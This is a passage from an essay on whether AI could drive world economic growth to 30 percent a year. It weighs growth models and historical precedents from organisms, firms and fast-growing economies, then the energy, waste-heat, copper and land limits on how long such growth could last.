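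Growth stopped accelerating while population kept rising, which is puzzling if more people bring more ideas. The usual explanation is that people began to have fewer children. Around 1880, families in richer countries started to get smaller even as incomes rose. Until then, new ideas had led to more people, who had more ideas. Afterwards, new ideas made people richer instead, and the number of inventors no longer rose with output. Births per woman later fell worldwide too, from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s.

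Kremer had expected the acceleration to end, because in his account faster technological progress eventually slows population growth. The time it takes to raise children limits how fast a population can grow. Once technology improves faster than that limit, incomes rise above subsistence, and at high incomes people have fewer children.

Smaller families can't be the whole explanation, though. World population is six times what it was in 1870, so in Kremer's simplest version technology should now be improving six times as fast. But in the United States, income per person is still growing at about the old rate. Ideas have become harder to find, so it takes ever more researchers to keep growth where it is. If more people produce more ideas but ideas also get harder to find, a population that grows at a steady rate produces steady growth in technology. Kremer's rough estimates imply that technology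 grows by 2 percent a year when population grows by 1 percent. By those numbers, the United Nations' high projection for 2100, with population growth of 0.7 percent, would support technology growth of only 1.4 percent.

Roodman's work suggests that scarce ideas could not have stopped the acceleration without a change in birth rates. In his model with several inputs, output still tends to explode when each discovery makes the next one harder, provided that people reinvest output in all the inputs, including population. In the notation of the previous section, where a negative φ means that ideas get harder to find, acceleration stops only if φ is below about −9. Roodman recalculates the estimate by Bloom and colleagues to suit his model and gets −3. His preferred figure for the whole period since 10,000 BCE is close to zero, so ideas may have become harder to find only recently.

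That favours the demographic explanation, and with it the case for explosive growth, because machines that can do research would restore the link between output and the number of researchers. However, American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in income per person hardly changed. This may be because ideas cross borders and a larger share of people now work in research. But it would then be a coincidence that the rising share of researchers offset both slower population growth and scarcer ideas for over a century. Roodman says no theory of steady growth is as straightforward as the one for acceleration, and he may well be right.

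### Two steps are a small sample

Before 1750, world growth had probably never stayed above half a percent a year for long. Growth of 3 percent, which doubles output every 23 years, would have seemed absurd to an economist of the time, but the lack of precedent would have been a bad reason to rule it out. The simplest argument against 30 percent growth is also that it has never happened.

But the opposite rule, expecting growth to accelerate because it has before, also has a poor record. Someone who applied it in 1 CE would have been wrong for a thousand years. In the 1960s, when world output was growing by 5 percent a year, they would have expected growth to reach 10 percent before long, but it fell to 3 or 4 percent.

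One can try to turn the two tenfold steps into a probability, and the answer then depends almost entirely on how one measures time. Assume that steps arrive at random at a constant average rate:

- There have been two in the 7,000 years since 5000 BCE. At that rate, the chance of another by 2100 is about 2 percent.
- World output doubled about 15 times over the same period, so there was one step for every seven or eight doublings. At 3 percent growth, output will double about three more times by 2100, and the chance of another step is about 34 percent.

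Counting doublings makes more sense if growth comes from people having ideas, while counting years makes more sense if the accelerations were accidents of history. This is because far more people have lived and worked in recent centuries than in the same number of ancient ones. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about the future of AI often stem from choices of time frame like this one, more than from technical questions. With only two events, the true rate could easily be three times higher or five times lower than either calculation assumes.

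History therefore makes a tenfold rise in the growth rate more believable than the last 150 years alone would suggest. But it doesn't make one likely without a specific reason to expect it, such as machines that could replace workers.

### Whether another step has begun

World output grew by 3.6 percent a year between 2010 and 2019, about as fast as in the 2000s but more slowly than in the 1960s. *Hyperbolic growth* takes the decline since the 1960s as weak evidence that growth has already peaked. The world economy grew by about 6 percent a year in 1965 and now grows by about 3.5 percent, having doubled three times since then. The essay suggests that such a long slowdown has never happened before.

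Roodman's series contains an earlier slowdown. World output grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 500 BCE, but by only 0.13 percent a year in the seventeenth century, when the economy was more than ten times as large. The Industrial Revolution followed. The ancient figure is unreliable, so this isn't strong evidence that slowdowns end, but it does weaken the claim that the current one is unprecedented.

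If computers were starting to replace other inputs throughout the economy, people and firms should be spending a rising share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and productivity should be growing faster. Both signs should appear before overall growth takes off, but the American figures given earlier show neither.

These signs say more about past computers than about AI systems that can do a person's whole job. They would also give little warning. Christiano, in the exchange with Garfinkel, imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two while it is still small. Here is what would happen if it began at 0.1 percent of world output and doubled every year, while everything else grew by 3 percent:

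| Years elapsed | Automated share of output | Growth of the world economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| 7 | 9.4% | 12% |
| 9 | 28% | 30% |

This assumes that the automated sector's products keep their price as they become abundant, which the Baumol effect could easily prevent. It also assumes that the sector could keep doubling every year once it was a quarter of the world economy. But for the first three or four years, nobody could detect the change in world growth figures. Growth rose from −0.7 percent in 2009 to 5.8 percent in 2010 just because the world was recovering from a recession. An economy on its way to 30 percent growth could look ordinary until about five years before it got there.

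## Organisms, firms and countries that have grown this fast

World output has never grown by 30 percent in a year, but many smaller systems have. Davidson points to them because some critics suspect that there is a fundamental limit on how quickly any complex system can grow. Microbes multiply far faster than 30 percent a year, people already run businesses that grow at that rate, and large economies have grown by 10 percent a year. But all of these grew inside something larger, which supplied food, trained workers or technology. Their relevance to the world economy depends on how much of their growth relied on that supply.

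### How fast living things multiply

Most organisms can double their numbers in far less than the 2.6 years that an economy growing by 30 percent needs, if they have all the food and space they want:

| Organism | Doubling time in very good conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Fastest bacteria | 10 minutes |
| Fastest algae | about 2 hours |
| Duckweed | 29 hours |
| Fruit flies | a day or more |
| Rats | 6 weeks |
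| African elephants | 10 years |
| People | 16 years |

Davidson gives the figure for bacteria, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* gives the one for algae. Sree, Sudakaran and Appenroth (2015) measured the duckweed's growth in a laboratory for *How Fast Can Angiosperms Grow?* The figures for flies and rats come from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), though the estimate for flies assumes that each female lays 100 eggs a day and every egg survives. The last row describes the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose families had about ten children each. Their population grew about 4 percent a year, from 443 in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950.

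Larger animals multiply more slowly. The ecologist Tom Fenchel found in *Intrinsic Rate of Natural Increase* (1974) that the maximum growth rate falls roughly with body weight to the power of −0.275, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy multiplies about 13 times more slowly. If the same rule held between rats and people, people could double their numbers in about six months. They take far longer because they have few children at a time and those children take many years to grow up.

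The two most intelligent animals in the table are the only ones that can't grow by 30 percent a year. This would count against Davidson's analogy if it meant that complicated things are slow to copy, but people are slow to copy partly because each child has to learn everything from scratch. A trained AI system can be running on a new computer the same day. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that long-run economic growth should be close to the fastest rate at which a population can grow. They put that rate at around 3 percent a year, a limit that machine workers would remove.

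Bacteria also show that a slow step needn't limit how fast something grows. *E. coli* takes 40 minutes to copy its genome but divides every 20 minutes. Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division* explains that it does this by starting new copies before the earlier ones are finished. A company whose factories take two years to build can do the same by starting the next factory before the first one opens, provided it can pay for both.

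### More of the same

Algae can copy themselves within hours using little more than sunlight, water and air, but nobody could run an economy on them. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* notes that they can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or carry energy over long distances. Forethought uses flies and rats for its comparison instead because they have brains, but concedes that even flies may be too weak and simple to rebuild an industrial economy.

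Having more of something also doesn't always make anyone better off. A colony of bacteria grows just by adding bacteria, but an economy growing by 30 percent a year would have to make each person much richer. Benjamin Jones gives the example of self-driving cars. Building more of them doesn't get anyone across town sooner, and might make the traffic worse. To make travel 1,000 times better, somebody would have to invent a different way to travel.

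Erdil and Besiroglu see "some kernel of truth" in this objection. They think explosive growth would be much harder if machines couldn't speed up research. Like Davidson, they add that most people could first catch up with what the rich already consume. That seems true of housing and medical care, but not of travel across town.

Davidson expects a related objection, that growth of 3 percent a year had a precedent of sorts, because people had seen populations grow quickly after plagues or on newly settled land long before economies grew that fast. He replies that mice and bacteria provide a similar precedent for 30 percent. They are a weaker precedent because, unlike the settlers, they have no farms, tools or trade.

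### When the food runs out

The simplest model of a population with limited food is the logistic equation:

growth rate of the population = *r* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

Here *N* is the population size, *r* is its growth rate when food is plentiful, and *K* is the largest population the food can support. VBD Hub's *Single Populations* calls population models bookkeeping, because they reduce all the chemistry inside the organisms to a few rates.

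Suppose 1,000 bacteria that can double every 20 minutes are in a flask with enough food for 10 billion. They take almost seven hours to reach a tenth of that number, and their growth rate is then still 90 percent of its maximum. Two hours later the flask is nine tenths full, and the growth rate has fallen to 10 percent of its maximum. So for most of that time, nobody could tell from the growth rate that a limit existed.

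Unlimited exponential growth soon gives impossible results. The University of Texas page *Exponential Population Growth* calculates that a single bacterium doubling every 20 minutes would cover the Earth a foot deep after 36 hours. The page says the layer would be eight feet deep after 39 hours, but at that rate it would take only 37. In later editions of *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin calculated that one pair of elephants, the slowest breeders known to him, would have almost 19 million living descendants after about 750 years. That requires growth of only 2.2 percent a year. He concluded that unlimited growth is impossible, according to LibreTexts' *Darwin's elephants*.

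That is a limit on size, and it leaves room for a long period of fast growth if the starting point is far enough below it. The table shows what the logistic equation gives for an economy that would grow by 40 percent a year if nothing held it back:

| Largest possible output (today = 1) | Output when growth falls below 30 percent | Years of growth above 30 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3 |
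| 100 | 22 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 220 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 220,000 | 37 |

Making the ceiling ten times higher adds only about seven years. It makes little difference to the early years, except in the first row, where the economy starts close to its ceiling.

Unlike bacteria in a flask, people can also raise the limits on their own growth, as they did with farming and fertiliser. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil doubts that this can go on. Physics World reports his view that resources limit economic growth just as light limits the growth of sunflowers, and that the effects are already visible in eroding soil and shrinking aquifers. If he is right that the economy is already near its limit, the first row of the table applies. That depends on how much energy and material a larger economy would need, which the comparison with sunflowers doesn't show.

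### Companies that double every few years

Companies are a closer comparison, since they produce things people pay for, but fast growth is uncommon even among them. In *The Vital 6 Per Cent* (2009), the British innovation foundation Nesta found that about 6 percent of British companies with at least ten employees had increased their staff by 20 percent a year or more over three years. The share that reached 30 percent must have been smaller.

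Fast growth in companies also tends not to last. *Are High-Growth Firms One-Hit Wonders?* (Daunfeldt and Halvarsson, 2015) found that Swedish companies that grew very fast in one three-year period were very unlikely to do so again in the next. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) found that long runs of fast profit growth among American listed companies were no more common than chance would produce.

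Size affects growth in companies, as it does in animals. Stanley and colleagues (1996), in *Scaling Behaviour in the Growth of Companies*, found that growth rates vary less among large American manufacturers than among small ones. The spread is roughly proportional to sales to the power of −0.15. If the growth rates of small companies typically differ from the average by 40 percentage points, those of companies with 10,000 times the sales differ by about 10, so growth of 30 percent becomes rare.

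Amazon is one exception. Its sales rose from $148 million in 1997 to $386 billion in 2020, or 41 percent a year for 23 years, not adjusted for inflation. From 2022 to 2024 they rose by about 11 percent a year.

The current exceptions are in AI. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled within a year to $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown even faster from a smaller base. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put their combined revenue at a yearly rate of $100 billion by July. Press reports from mid-2025 put it at roughly $17 billion, so it grew about sixfold in a year.

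This weakens an argument that Davidson took seriously in 2021. If the whole economy were about to grow explosively, some part of it should already be doing so, and the economist William Nordhaus had found little sign of that in American data up to 2014. Five of his seven tests found evidence against explosive growth, and the other two suggested it might arrive around 2100. Davidson concluded that explosive growth was unlikely within two decades, but he allowed that machine learning might be an early sign. His best figure was a forecast that the deep learning market would grow 42 percent a year.

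The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is now about 0.1 percent of world output, the share at which the automated sector in the earlier example began its nine-year climb. But Davidson warned that many small sectors grow quickly for a while and never affect the world's growth rate. To affect it, these companies would have to keep doubling their revenue for years and keep their prices up as AI became abundant.

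Nvidia shows how hard it is to sustain fast growth as the base gets larger. Its quarterly revenue is now about $59 billion higher than a year ago, an increase of $235 billion at an annual rate. World output is roughly $115 trillion, so growth of 30 percent would mean adding about 150 times as much in a single year. If Nvidia's revenue kept doubling annually, it would match today's world output after eight years.

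### Where a company's growth comes from

Revenue also overstates what a company adds to the economy. AI companies rent computers from cloud providers, which buy their chips from Nvidia, so the same dollar can appear in the revenue of all three, while gross world product counts it once.

A growing company also takes workers and customers from other companies. Suppose a company produces 0.1 percent of a country's output and grows 30 percent by hiring 30 percent more people. If those people produced five sixths as much in their old jobs, their new employer gains 0.03 percent of national output and their old employers lose 0.025 percent, so the country gains 0.005 percent. The world's companies can't all grow this way at once, because there would be nobody left to hire.

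A company with machine workers could build new staff without taking them from anyone, so its growth would not reduce the labour available to other employers. The analogy between firms and economies therefore depends on the same assumption as the growth models, that output can be used to produce more labour.

Companies provide decent evidence about management. Benjamin Jones doubts 30 percent growth partly because new technology on that scale would need new equipment, infrastructure and skills almost at once. At a company whose staff grows by 30 percent a year, at most 27 percent of the employees have been there for more than five years. Amazon coped with such growth for two decades while building warehouses and data centres around the world. But it hired people who were already educated and delivered parcels on roads that governments had built. An economy growing at that rate would have to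 expand its schools and roads as well.

The number of some physical products in the world has also grown this fast. Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the world's solar capacity rose from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to about 1,860 in 2024, or 32 percent a year for 14 years, in an industry that needs factories, ships and installation crews. The number of robots, which matters more for machine labour, most recently doubled over six years, a rate of 12 percent a year.

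### The fastest countries and cities

Davidson answers an objection that even China, during its catch-up with richer countries, never sustained growth above 10 percent. That is slightly wrong, and for smaller economies a limit of 10 percent is completely wrong. The table uses national accounts and World Bank figures:

| Economy | Period | Average yearly growth | Main source of growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
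| Shenzhen | 1980–1984 | 58% | migration and foreign investment |
| Equatorial Guinea | 1996–2004 | roughly 40% | oil |
| Guyana | 2020–2024 | 40% | oil |
| Rwanda | 1995 | 35% | recovery from the genocide |
| United States | 1941–1943 | 18% | war production |
| China | 2002–2011 | 10.7% | catch-up |

Rwanda's 35 percent growth is the easiest case to discount. Its output had halved in 1994, so even after that growth it was a third smaller than before the genocide.

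The oil booms lasted longer. Equatorial Guinea came very close to a decade of explosive growth, and its output rose more than twentyfold. Guyana started pumping offshore oil at the end of 2019, and its economy was more than five times as large in 2024 as in 2019. Both countries have small populations, and both bought drilling equipment and expertise that already existed abroad. Guyana's non-oil economy grew by about 12 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, which is very fast but less than half of 30 percent. GDP also counts the profits of foreign oil companies, and most people in Equatorial Guinea stayed poor.

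Guyana could also sell all its oil without lowering the price much, because it produces less than 1 percent of the world's supply. If world oil production had risen as quickly as Guyana's, the price would have collapsed. A small economy can avoid the Baumol effect and the shortage of essential tasks by specialising in whatever it can expand and importing the rest, but the world as a whole has to make everything it uses.

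Shenzhen was a town of about 300,000 people next to Hong Kong when China made it a special economic zone in 1980. By official figures its economy grew by 20.7 percent a year until 2019. Its population rose by more than 10 percent a year over roughly the same period, to over 17 million. Output per person therefore grew by about 9 percent a year, close to the rate for China as a whole. Shenzhen grew faster than the country almost entirely by attracting people, as fast-growing companies do.

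China itself is a better test because it has more than a billion people and little immigration. It still relied on technology that other countries had invented, and on foreign customers for much of what its factories made.

The United States during the Second World War is the only case in the table of a country at the technological frontier. Its output rose by 64 percent in three years. Unemployment had been almost 15 percent in 1940, so factories could hire many idle workers, and the government bought what they built. Growth slowed in 1944, and output fell by more than 11 percent in 1946, when the orders stopped. The figures also depend on the prices statisticians assign to bombers. Still, the wartime boom suggests that a very advanced economy can grow at well over half the explosive rate for a few years if it suddenly has more labour, which machine workers would provide, and a reason to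 use it.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Benjamin Jones and Davidson disagree about whether catch-up growth should count. When Davidson suggested that AI could bring everyone to the living standards of today's rich, Jones replied that this was a different claim from the one in the growth models. He had taken 30 percent to mean growth in the United States or another leading economy. Average income there is about 100 times as high as in the poorest countries, and he said economists mostly blame the gap on bad government, including corruption, civil conflict and weak property rights. He saw no argument that AI would solve those problems.

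Davidson answered that a shortage of skills also keeps countries poor, and that AI could supply skills directly. He noted as evidence that highly skilled people who move to poor countries usually earn salaries close to those in rich countries. That is a reasonable point, but those people often work for foreign companies or aid agencies, which bring some of their own institutions.

Even if the whole world caught up with American incomes, that would provide only about seven and a half years of growth at 30 percent. American income per person was about seven times Davidson's figure of $10,000 for the world average. After that, growth would have to come from moving the frontier, or from raising everyone to the level of the rich.

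They also disagree about what a multiple of a growth rate means. Davidson says that 30 percent is only three times what large economies have already achieved. Jones thinks such ratios are misleading. If ancient growth was close to zero, growth has already risen by an almost infinite factor, and by that logic 300 percent a year would be plausible too. Davidson responds by counting only rates that lasted while world output doubled several times. Jones's objection doesn't apply to China's 10 percent, which is measured well enough, but "three times" still makes the step sound easy. A government that needs four years to build a power station has to plan for an economy 46 percent larger at 10 percent growth, and almost three times as large at 30 percent.

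### Growing without outside help

Amazon and the solar industry each grew by 30 percent a year for more than a decade, and they are among the most complicated things people have organised. Complexity alone therefore doesn't rule out such growth. A critic has to identify a specific obstacle that would stop the world economy from growing this fast, such as a task that machines can't do or a mine that takes too long to open.

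These cases don't rule out a slow input that would hold back a whole economy, because the fast growers could leave the slow work to others. Amazon didn't have to raise and educate its workers, and Guyana didn't have to build the shipyards that made its drilling equipment. For the same reason, more examples of fast-growing companies or cities wouldn't help much. It would be more useful to know whether machines could make every input that the rest of the economy now supplies, at the same pace. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, attempts that calculation with data on American industry and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

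Jones and Davidson hold fairly similar views on how long such growth could last. Jones calculates that a century of 30 percent growth would make people 250 billion times richer, which he considers practically the same as a singularity. He finds a limited period of such growth, perhaps a decade, more plausible. Davidson agrees that such growth is less plausible the longer it is supposed to last, at least for the goods and services people consume.

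## Energy, heat and materials: how large the economy could become

How long growth of 30 percent a year could last depends partly on how much bigger the economy can get before it reaches the planet's limits. Physicists who study this question usually start with energy, because all production uses energy and the supply is fairly easy to measure.

### Murphy's argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego. In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math, he notes that American energy use has grown by 2.9 percent a year since 1650. He lowers this to 2.3 percent, which means a tenfold increase every century, and asks how long growth at that rate could continue.

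Covering all the world's land with solar panels of 20 percent efficiency would yield about 7,000 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). In Murphy's calculation, which Resilience reprinted in full, energy use reaches that level after 275 years. It equals all the sunlight absorbed by the Earth's surface after 400 years, the Sun's total output after 1,350 years, and the output of every star in the Milky Way after 2,450 years. The last step is impossible, since even light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Murphy admits that his assumptions are "deeply flawed". He wants to show that growth in energy use has to stop, and he expects it to stop much earlier for other reasons.

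At 30 percent a year, a tenfold increase takes 8.8 years instead of a hundred. The calculation needs only two figures:

- People use about 20 terawatts. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) gives a total supply of just over 600 exajoules for 2025, or 19 terawatts.
- The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Sunlight delivers 1,360 watts per square metre to the disc that the planet presents to the Sun, which comes to about 174,000 terawatts, and 30 percent of that bounces back into space.

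The Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people now use. If energy use rose by 30 percent a year, it would exceed all absorbed sunlight after about 33 years (ln 6,000 / ln 1.3).

### Checking the 2026 tables

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, by Robert Nachtrieb of MIT and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin, extends Murphy's list and links it to AI's electricity demand. They calculate a coefficient *k* for each limit. For most limits, *k* is the logarithm of the ratio of the limit to present energy use. The time left before reaching a limit is *k*/*r*, where *r* is the continuously compounded growth rate. Their "15 percent" therefore means about 16 percent a year, and growth of 30 percent a year means *r* = 0.262.

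| Limit | *k* | Years at *r* = 0.15 | Years at 30 percent a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 9.07 | 60 | 35 |
| Waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100 °C | 10.0 | 67 | 38 |
| Fusion uses up the deuterium in the oceans | 22.0 | 147 | 86 |
| The whole output of the Sun | 30.6 | 204 | 117 |
| Expansion to other stars at the speed of light | 35.5 | 237 | 129 |

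Deuterium is the heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors would burn. By Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate, the oceans hold over twenty million times as much energy in this form as all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium contain. The last row applies because a civilisation that needs 30 percent more energy each year has to reach new stars ever faster. Its frontier would have to outrun light once it was 11 light years from the Sun. (The coefficients for deuterium and for the speed of light change a little with the growth rate, and the last column allows for this.)

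Most of the arithmetic is right, but the calculated time to boiling is slightly too long. The calculation starts from 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates into space, but the surface averages 288 kelvin. Using 288 lowers *k* to 9.3 and shortens the time to boiling at 30 percent growth from 38 years to 35.

A larger problem is that the calculation applies the growth rate of AI's electricity use to all energy from the first year. Data centres used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, or about 1.5 of the 633 exajoules that Nachtrieb and Smith start from. If only that part grew at their rate of 15 percent a year, every limit in the table would come about 40 years later. They do separate AI's electricity use from other energy use in a simulation, where solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100 and deuterium lasts until 2200. But the simulation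 leaves out heat. In its last year, fusion would release about 600,000 times as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, enough to make the ground hotter than the Sun's surface.

These corrections move the dates by years or decades, but they don't change the basic point for growth of 30 percent a year. The time left depends on the logarithm of the ceiling, so a ceiling ten times higher adds less than nine years.

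### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it first drives a car or runs a computer. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) put this heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface today, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse effect of human emissions. Waste heat is therefore negligible today, but switching to clean energy wouldn't remove it, since a fusion plant would heat the planet even though it emits no carbon dioxide.

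The Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, and the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Suppose energy use rises to 60 times today's level, or 1,200 terawatts, which takes 15.6 years at 30 percent growth a year. That is 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so the planet has to radiate 1 percent more. Its temperature must rise by a factor of 1.01^(1/4), or 1.0025, which is 0.7 °C for a surface at 288 kelvin.

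That figure is too low, because a warmer atmosphere holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the United Nations climate panel's sixth assessment, estimate that with such feedbacks the Earth sheds only 1.16 watts per square metre more for each degree of warming. The extra waste heat would come to 2.3 watts per square metre, so the eventual warming would be about 2 °C. Here is how it continues:

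| Energy use (today = 1) | Years at 30 percent | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming from the fourth-power law alone | Warming with feedbacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 15.6 | 1% | 0.7 °C | 2 °C |
| 120 | 18.2 | 2% | 1.4 °C | 4 °C |
| 300 | 21.7 | 5% | 3.5 °C | 10 °C |

The last figure is rough, because Forster and colleagues expect the feedbacks to strengthen as the planet warms. All of this would be in addition to greenhouse warming.

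The heat would take time to raise temperatures, because the oceans warm slowly and have absorbed 91 percent of the extra energy the planet has gained in recent decades. At ordinary growth rates, this delay would leave time to react, but an economy growing by 30 percent a year would be almost fourteen times larger ten years after releasing the heat.

Removing all the carbon dioxide that humans have added to the air would offset 2.16 watts per square metre, nearly as much as the waste heat from a 60-fold rise in energy use. Reflecting another 1 percent of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs would offset about as much. Either would be an enormous project and would allow less than three more years of growth, because energy use would double again in that time.

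If the economy kept its present fuels, which are 86 percent fossil, greenhouse gases would do more damage than waste heat, and do it sooner. Energy-related emissions were about 36 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. If they grew 30 percent a year, they would total about 8 trillion tonnes over 15.6 years. At the climate panel's central estimate of 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes, that would add another 3.6 °C of warming. Much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries, so this warming, unlike waste heat, would persist even if people later used less energy.

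### Solar power adds less heat

Solar panels run on energy that the planet would partly have absorbed anyway. They add heat only because they are darker than what they cover. Balbi and Lingam write the added heat as

extra heat = (*A* − *A*ₛ) / (1 − *A*ₛ) × power captured

where *A* is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects and *A*ₛ is the share that the panels reflect. If these are 30 and 10 percent, each unit of captured power adds 0.22 units of heat. Coal, fission and fusion add at least one unit for each unit of energy, since all their heat is new. Switching from fusion to solar would therefore allow 4.5 times as much energy for the same warming, or almost six more years of 30 percent growth.

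This is the best case for solar, because the formula counts all the light a panel absorbs as useful power. If a panel turns 22 percent of that light into electricity, the extra heat is about equal to the electricity produced. A fusion plant that is 40 percent efficient would release 2.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity, so solar would allow only three or four more years of growth than fusion. Panels floating on the sea would add almost no heat, because water reflects even less light than they do.

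### Less energy for each dollar of output

All these dates assume that energy use rises as fast as output, but it has risen more slowly. According to the Energy Institute, the world economy has grown 14-fold in 75 years while energy demand has grown sixfold. The energy used per dollar of output fell by about 1.1 percent a year, and each doubling of output took 60 percent more energy. Economists call this relative decoupling, as distinct from absolute decoupling, in which energy use falls while output grows.

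Material use has also grown, though more slowly than the economy. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that people extracted about 30 billion tonnes of metals, minerals, fuels and crops in 1970 and 107 billion in 2024, while the economy grew roughly fivefold.

There are reasons to doubt that this trend can go much further. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), Murphy cites a study of Switzerland, where much of the apparent saving came from moving industry abroad, though this doesn't affect the figures for the world as a whole. Helmut Haberl and colleagues raise a more serious objection in a review of 835 studies. They found that output has often grown faster than the use of materials and fuel, but not faster than the useful energy left after losses in engines and power plants. This suggests that much of the past saving came from better engines and power plants, whose efficiency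 can't exceed 100 percent.

Reducing energy losses could still allow some growth. Burning fossil fuels loses roughly two thirds of their energy, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. Without those losses, the same fuel would do three times as much work, enough for about four years of 30 percent growth. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. He expects much less than a tenfold improvement in most uses, so efficiency in this narrow sense would sustain that growth for less than nine years.

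How fast energy use would rise if the economy grew 30 percent a year depends on what caused past decoupling. If efficiency improves by about 1 percent a year however fast the economy grows, energy use would rise by almost 29 percent a year. If efficiency improves whenever output doubles, because people replace old equipment and learn from experience, energy use would rise by about 20 percent a year. The last row below shows a much more favourable case.

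| Yearly growth of energy use while output grows 30 percent | Years until waste heat is 1 percent of absorbed sunlight | Output by then (today = 1) | Years until energy use equals all absorbed sunlight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 16 | 60 | 33 |
| 29% (efficiency improves with time) | 16 | 72 | 35 |
| 20% (efficiency improves with output) | 23 | 420 | 49 |
| 10% | 43 | 78,000 | 91 |

In the last row, each unit of energy would have to produce 1,300 times as much value after 43 years as it does today. Better motors and power plants might increase that value threefold or even tenfold. The rest would have to come from shifting to products that need little energy.

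Thinking is one such product. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts and, by the estimate used earlier, has the computing power of 1.6 human brains. Giving every person on Earth a machine assistant with the computing power of one brain would take less than 4 terawatts before cooling, which would raise the world's energy use by about 18 percent. According to figures in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware doubles every 23 months, a gain of 44 percent a year. If the whole economy's energy efficiency could improve that fast, output could grow by 30 percent a year while energy use fell.

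But by the same figures, Nvidia's installed computing power is doubling every ten months. Even if every chip were as efficient as the best new ones, their total energy use would rise by about 60 percent a year. Ecological economists use the term "rebound" for people running more of something when it becomes cheaper to run. Using a machine to design a house also saves little of the energy that goes into its bricks.

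### Whether value can rise on fixed energy

Energy use has to level off eventually, and output could then grow only if people kept getting more value from the same energy. In his later article *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), Murphy argues that economic growth would have to stop too.

Murphy imagines an economy in which half of all spending goes to physical goods when their supply stops growing. If the economy still grows tenfold, physical goods end up with 5 percent of spending, and after another tenfold increase with 0.5 percent. At 30 percent growth this would take less than 18 years. Food and energy would then be almost free, even though everyone needs them and their supply is fixed. Murphy thinks this is absurd, because one rich person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. He concludes that the share of spending on physical goods must stop falling at some point, and that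 growth then stops too. If the share could not fall below 25 percent, an arbitrary figure he uses as an illustration, the economy could double only once more, which would take 2.6 years at 30 percent growth.

This is the weak-link argument of Aghion and the two Joneses, with energy in place of human labour, so their ceiling formula applies. If payments for energy make up 5 percent of all income when its supply stops growing, and everything else becomes unlimited, the ceiling on output depends on the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs. At an elasticity of 0.3, output could rise 3.6-fold, which would take 5 years at 30 percent growth. At 0.5, it could rise 20-fold, which would take 11 years, and at 0.8, it could rise 160,000-fold, which would take 46 years.

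Farming's share of the economy shrank, although everyone still has to eat, while farmers kept producing more food. If the harvest had stayed fixed as the economy grew, food would probably have taken a larger share of spending. The history of farming therefore doesn't answer Murphy's argument, though people sometimes cite it against him.

Energy can be essential without being scarce. The average person now uses energy at a rate of about 2,400 watts. At 60 times that rate, few people would want more for heating, travel or cooking, so demand for these uses would hardly raise the price. Energy would hold growth back only if the new things people wanted also took a lot of energy to make, and a better medicine or film may take no more than a worse one.

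So value can probably keep rising for a long time on fixed energy, and Murphy's claim that growth must end soon after energy use levels off seems too strong. Growth of 30 percent a year is much more doubtful, because every ten years people would have to get about fourteen times as much value out of the same food, buildings and power. Improvements in quality have never come close to that pace across a whole economy.

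### Copper, land and water

Most metals are too abundant in the Earth's crust to run out, but the deposits worth mining are limited. The United States Geological Survey estimates that copper reserves are about 980 million tonnes and that mines produce 23 million tonnes a year. If mining grew by 30 percent a year, the reserves would last nine and a half years. All the copper that geologists have identified or expect to find, about 5 billion tonnes, would last a little over 15. People can recycle copper, though, and aluminium, which makes up about 8 percent of the crust, can replace it in most cables.

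Land would run out in about the same time. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up. If built-up land grew in proportion to output, at 30 percent a year, it would cover all habitable land after 16 years, leaving no room for farms. Building upwards or at sea would allow more time.

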